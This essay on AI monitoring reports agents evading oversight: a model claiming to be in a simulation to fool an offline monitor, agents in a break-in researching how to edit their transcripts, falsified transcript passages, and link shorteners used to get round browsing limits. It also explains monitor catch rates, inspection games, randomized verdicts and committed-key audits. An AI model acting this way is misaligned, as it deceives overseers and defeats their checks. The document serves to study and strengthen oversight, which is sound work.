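Keeping the inputs needed for replay can also help a company detect more, because a better monitor can find things in old transcripts that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and reported them on 30 July. That search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, including a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

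Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained, or about 2%. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish how often such a search misses incidents, and the filter would have discarded any incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript.

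The stored transcripts also let Anthropic test whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors included the one in Claude Code and an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards and is mainly meant to catch sabotage.

| Agent | Actions that Claude Code's monitor would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% with the agent's reasoning removed |
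| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Only the reasoning in which the agent noticed the harm it had caused |

Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation persuaded the offline monitor that its actions were harmless. Hiding the reasoning solved that problem, but would have made the monitor miss the internal model's attack, which the monitor recognised only from the reasoning. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three. Anthropic could make this comparison because it had kept the complete transcripts, not just the verdicts. It didn't need to reproduce any earlier verdict exactly.

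Stored inputs are most valuable when the original monitoring failed completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the filters for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so there were no verdicts to replay. Anthropic still had the raw conversations and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review what the contractors had written.

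A company can also search saved transcripts for tricks it didn't know about when the agent was running. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits on the web pages it could open. A monitor written before anyone had thought of this might well have ignored a shortened link. Once the company knows about the trick, it can look for every earlier use of it, provided it hasn't deleted the transcripts to protect the people mentioned in them.

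Such a search can't undo the harm, and it depends on transcripts that the agents haven't altered. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Henry reports that the agents in that incident had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications.

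## When is it useful that oversight cannot be predicted?

People at the manager's company can read only some of the emails that the monitor allows. If everybody knows which emails will be read, anyone who wants to leak the customers' balances can use one that won't be. Choosing the emails unpredictably prevents this, and an auditor can still check afterwards that the company chose fairly. The case for making the monitor's verdict unpredictable is much weaker.

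### Inspection games

Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following a rule that they may gain by breaking. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and now includes accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Suppose an employee gains 1 from a leak that nobody inspects and loses 9 from one that somebody does. If reviewers read each email with probability p, the employee's expected gain from a leak is

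(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is negative whenever p is above 10%, so reading 11% of emails at random deters anyone who cares only about these gains and losses. Suppose the reviewers instead read everything sent during one known tenth of the working week. A leak in those hours would certainly lose 9, but a leak at any other time would certainly gain 1. The reviewers would do about as much work, but 90% of emails would carry no risk.

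If reviewers notice only 80% of the leaks they read, the threshold rises to 12.5% of emails. It also rises with the value of the leak. For a gain g and a loss l, the reading rate has to exceed g / (g + l), so a leak worth 50 to the employee would require reading about 85% of emails, and the company might as well read them all. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into areas where cheaters have more to gain.

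Repeating random checks also makes them more likely to catch a given fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls at random each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is 32% in one year and 69% over three. If the auditor inspected the same eight every year, they would never find faults in the other twelve.

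The inspector can announce the rate of inspection, and usually should. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) shows that if an inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rule for as long as inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it sometimes breaks the rule. The company can therefore tell its staff that it reads 11% of emails, provided it doesn't reveal which ones. It should also decide at random, separately for each email, whether to read it. If it reviewed exactly 1,100 emails a month and staff could count the reviews, the deterrent would disappear after the last one.

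Committing to a rate of checking also avoids what game theorists call the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a game in which a heavier penalty for an AI system makes its auditor check less often, because the penalty seems to be enough of a deterrent, and the system behaves no better. The paper adds that people in laboratory experiments do inspect less when penalties are higher, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

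### Ticket checks in Munich

Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Dodging the fare stops being worthwhile once the probability of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, the threshold would be 5%. Munich's real figures came close to this ratio.

The theory also predicts that if a check costs €1.50 per passenger, 2.5% of passengers will travel without a ticket, because fines then exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't truly random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Low takings could also mean that fewer people were dodging, so the case doesn't prove that the checks were predictable. Still, a company's checks would be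 just as easy to recognise if its system visibly held back the emails it had picked for review.

### Can random checks deter an AI agent?

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Neoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning AI oversight as a game between attackers and resource-limited defenders. The attackers include malicious people and "worst-case failure modes". Inspections can deter people because they can weigh up the risk of being inspected, but no inspection rate will deter an agent from attaching the wrong spreadsheet by mistake.

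An agent that breaks rules deliberately is harder to deter. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from a penalty. It may still reason about whether anyone will check, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they researched how to edit their transcripts. Random review might therefore lead some agents to hide their behaviour better instead of changing it.

Random review shows what the monitor misses, even if it deters nobody. If people read only the emails the monitor found suspicious, they would learn nothing about its mistakes on the rest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes hidden random checks of outputs that the auditor did not flag, to find errors it missed. If 1% of allowed emails are false allows, a random sample of 300 allowed emails will contain at least one 95% of the time.

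### Why a random verdict needs its own justification

When emails are selected for review at random, the person who reads them can still apply one standard to all of them. If the verdict is random, the monitor can examine two identical emails and approve one but refuse the other. Random selection can at most delay the manager, while a random verdict can result in a refusal that somebody else would not have received.

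The main argument for random verdicts is that an attacker can't tailor an input to a decision that isn't yet fixed. Researchers have developed this argument mathematically for classifiers that face slightly altered inputs, mostly images. They assume the attacker knows everything about the classifier except the outcome of the random draw.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) suppose that an attacker loses λ points for altering an input and gains 1 if the attack succeeds. They prove that, under this assumption, no deterministic classifier is the best possible. A defender can improve on any deterministic classifier by using it most of the time and switching at random to a second one, chosen to resist the best attack on the first. That attack then sometimes fails. The second classifier has weaknesses of its own, but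 the defender uses it with a probability below λ, so an attack that works only against the second gains less than λ on average, and the attacker does better not to try it.

This score counts the attacker's costs as a benefit to the defender, but a company may not care about those costs. The practical gains are also uncertain. Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture of classifiers was 55% accurate under attack on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 42% for a single classifier. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found such mixtures more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

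Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, study an attacker who pays nothing to alter an input. They give an exact formula for the error rate of a mixture under attack:

error of the mixture = average error of its members − matching-penny gap

The gap measures how often an attacker could fool the members separately but not all at once. Suppose monitor A fails on 10% of cases under attack and monitor B on 14%, and the company picks one at random for each case. In 8% of cases, each monitor can be fooled, but no single input fools both. An attacker has to guess which monitor will run in those cases and is wrong half the time, so the gap is 4 points. The two monitors' average failure rate is 12%, so the mixture fails on 12 − 4 = 8% of cases, which is better than either monitor alone. If the same inputs fooled both monitors,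 the gap would be zero and the company would do better to use A every time.

So mixing can do better than any of its members alone. But the same paper proves that with only two possible verdicts, some deterministic combination of the members does at least as well. The table shows why, using an extreme case in which every leak has a version that gets past A and another that gets past B, but none that gets past both. On harmless emails, A wrongly blocks 2% and B wrongly blocks a different 2%.

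| How the company uses the monitors | Leaks that get through | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 2% |
| A or B, chosen at random | 50% | 2% |
| Both, blocking if either objects | 0% | 4% |
| Both, blocking only if both object | 100% | 0% |

The random choice is far better than A alone. But its two error rates are the averages of the rates for the two fixed rules in the last two rows, so one of those rules will be at least as good as the random choice, however the company weighs leaks against false alarms.

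The general proof works the same way. If a random monitor blocks input x with probability h(x), a company can replace it with a rule that blocks whenever h(x) is above some threshold. Under attack, the random monitor's error rate is at least the average error rate of these rules over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one of them does no worse than the random monitor. A threshold rule depends on every member of the mixture, whereas fixing the seed would be like always using A.

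The deterministic rule takes more compute, because the company has to run both monitors on every email. If the randomness comes from sampled reasoning, the company would need many runs to estimate h(x). *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to replace a random classifier with a deterministic one that performs about as well, by drawing the random numbers in advance and taking a majority vote. A company with enough compute for only one run per email may still have a reason to choose its monitor at random.

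The proof also fails when there are more than two verdicts. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite an example in which a random classifier beats every deterministic one, and *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) concludes that randomness can be crucial in such cases. Many monitors, including *AgentTrust*, have more than two verdicts. But an attacker mostly cares whether the action runs, which has only two possible answers, so the exception probably matters less for monitors than for image classifiers.

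These results concern the average outcome of a single attempt, but an agent may be able to try again. If a monitor blocks each attempted leak independently with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A random verdict therefore needs a limit on attempts, such as Claude Code's rule of stopping the agent after three denials in a row. Such a limit also means that the agent loses something when an attempt fails, and Pinot and colleagues found that randomness helps under that condition.

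People who alter their own data to get a better decision pose a similar problem. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that random classifiers can resist this manipulation better than deterministic ones, but warns that existing regulations may restrict their use. A rule that required only that decisions be replayable could still allow random classifiers, because the operator can record the seed and use it to reproduce each decision.

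### Is it fairer to leave some decisions to chance?

Some philosophers defend randomness for a different reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions, which are not normally a moral problem, can become one when many institutions use the same algorithm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If they all use the same software, they may all reject the same 10%. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject only about one suitable applicant in ten billion. The employers make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but independent errors are spread across more applicants.

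*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving them a chance. The paper adds that institutions that always choose the same candidates can't learn how the others would have done.

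The lottery argument hardly applies to the manager's email. Permission to send it isn't scarce, since allowing her email takes nothing away from a colleague. The risk also falls on the customers, who have not agreed to a lottery over their balances. But human reviewers' time is scarce. If 100 people with equally strong cases appeal in a week and the company can hear only 20, a lottery would be a fair way to choose the 20.

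Creel and Hellman's argument applies better here. If hundreds of companies rent the same monitor and it misreads requests from people writing in a second language, those people's agents could be blocked wherever they work. But random seeds won't help them if the monitor misreads their requests on every run. If its verdicts do vary between runs, a random draw would let through some real leaks along with the harmless emails. It would be better to correct the error and let a person overrule the monitor. Companies could also use different monitors, though models from different suppliers often share mistakes. Kim (2017) similarly warns in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that randomisation can't guarantee an absence of bias, because bias often comes from society rather than the code.

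### Unpredictable beforehand, checkable afterwards

Random selection creates a problem for the auditor. Suppose reviewers never read any of the 50 emails that a director sent last month. If each email had an 11% chance of being read, this would happen by luck only about 0.3% of the time, but the company could still say that it did. The manager might have the opposite suspicion. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a person picked for an audit may wonder whether the rule chose them or an official singled them out. Publishing the selection program doesn't settle this, because each run makes new random choices.

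Their solution is to derive all the random choices from one secret number and commit to that number in advance. The company could apply it to email reviews as follows:

1. Before the month begins, the company generates a long random key, k, and computes its hash, C = H(k). It sends C to the auditor along with the review rate of 11%. C is the commitment. Nobody can work out k from it, and the company can't later produce a different key that matches.
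2. The auditor replies with a random number, v.
3. The mail gateway numbers the month's 10,000 emails in the order in which they leave. For email n, a program computes uₙ = F(k, v ‖ n). Here F is a keyed hash, which turns its input into a random-looking number between 0 and 1 that nobody can predict without the key.
4. If uₙ is below 0.11, the email goes to a reviewer. Email 4,817 might get 0.083 and go to review, while email 4,818 gets 0.642 and does not.
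5. After the month ends, the company gives the auditor k. The auditor checks that its hash is C, recomputes all 10,000 numbers and compares the result with the list of emails that people reviewed.

| Who | What they can check during the month | What they can check once the auditor has the key |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | The announced review rate | Whether the rule selected her email, by asking the auditor |
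| The reviewers | The emails selected so far | Whether anyone kept a selected email from them |
| The auditor | That the company fixed its key before the first email | That the company reviewed every selected email, and that it added none by hand |

The auditor's number, v, stops the company from choosing a key to spare particular emails. Without it, the company could test keys until it found one that spared emails 1 to 50, then give the director's emails those numbers. This would take about 340 attempts on average, which a computer could make in a fraction of a second. Because the company has to commit to k before it receives v, it can't know which emails a key will spare.

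After that, anyone who holds both numbers can predict every selection, so the company should keep the key away from people who send emails or control their numbering. A lottery association's employee exploited a similar weakness by installing software on the computer that made the draws and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets. In 2015, a US court sentenced the employee to ten years in prison for rigging a game.

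If the key leaks early, anyone who has it can predict the random schedule. If it leaks after 10 days of a 30-day month, about 6,700 emails are still to come, and anyone with the key can identify the roughly 5,900 that nobody will review. For those emails, the employee in the first example is again certain to gain 1. Using a separate key for each day would limit the damage to a single day's emails, and the auditor could receive each key the following morning. The extra commitments would add almost no data, since each is only a short hash.

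The company might also refuse to hand over the key or claim to have lost it. The commitment doesn't prevent this, but the auditor will know that something is wrong and can treat the audit as failed. The scheme also doesn't reveal emails that never received a number, so the auditor needs an independent count of outgoing messages.

The same key can supply the monitor's seeds. The program could compute a second keyed hash from each email's number and the word "seed", and use the result to seed the monitor's random draws. An agent couldn't predict the seed before sending the email. An auditor who received the key later could recompute the seed and, if inference is exactly repeatable, reproduce the verdict. If the program hashed the email's contents instead of its number, an identical email would get the same seed, so an agent would gain nothing by resending it.

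Kroll and colleagues also describe how zero-knowledge proofs can be used to check such calculations without disclosing the secret key. The company could prove that it had selected email 4,817 correctly under the committed key. Such proofs are still slow for a whole language model, but here they would need to cover only a few hashes. The company could then answer the manager on the day she asked, without revealing which emails it would select next.
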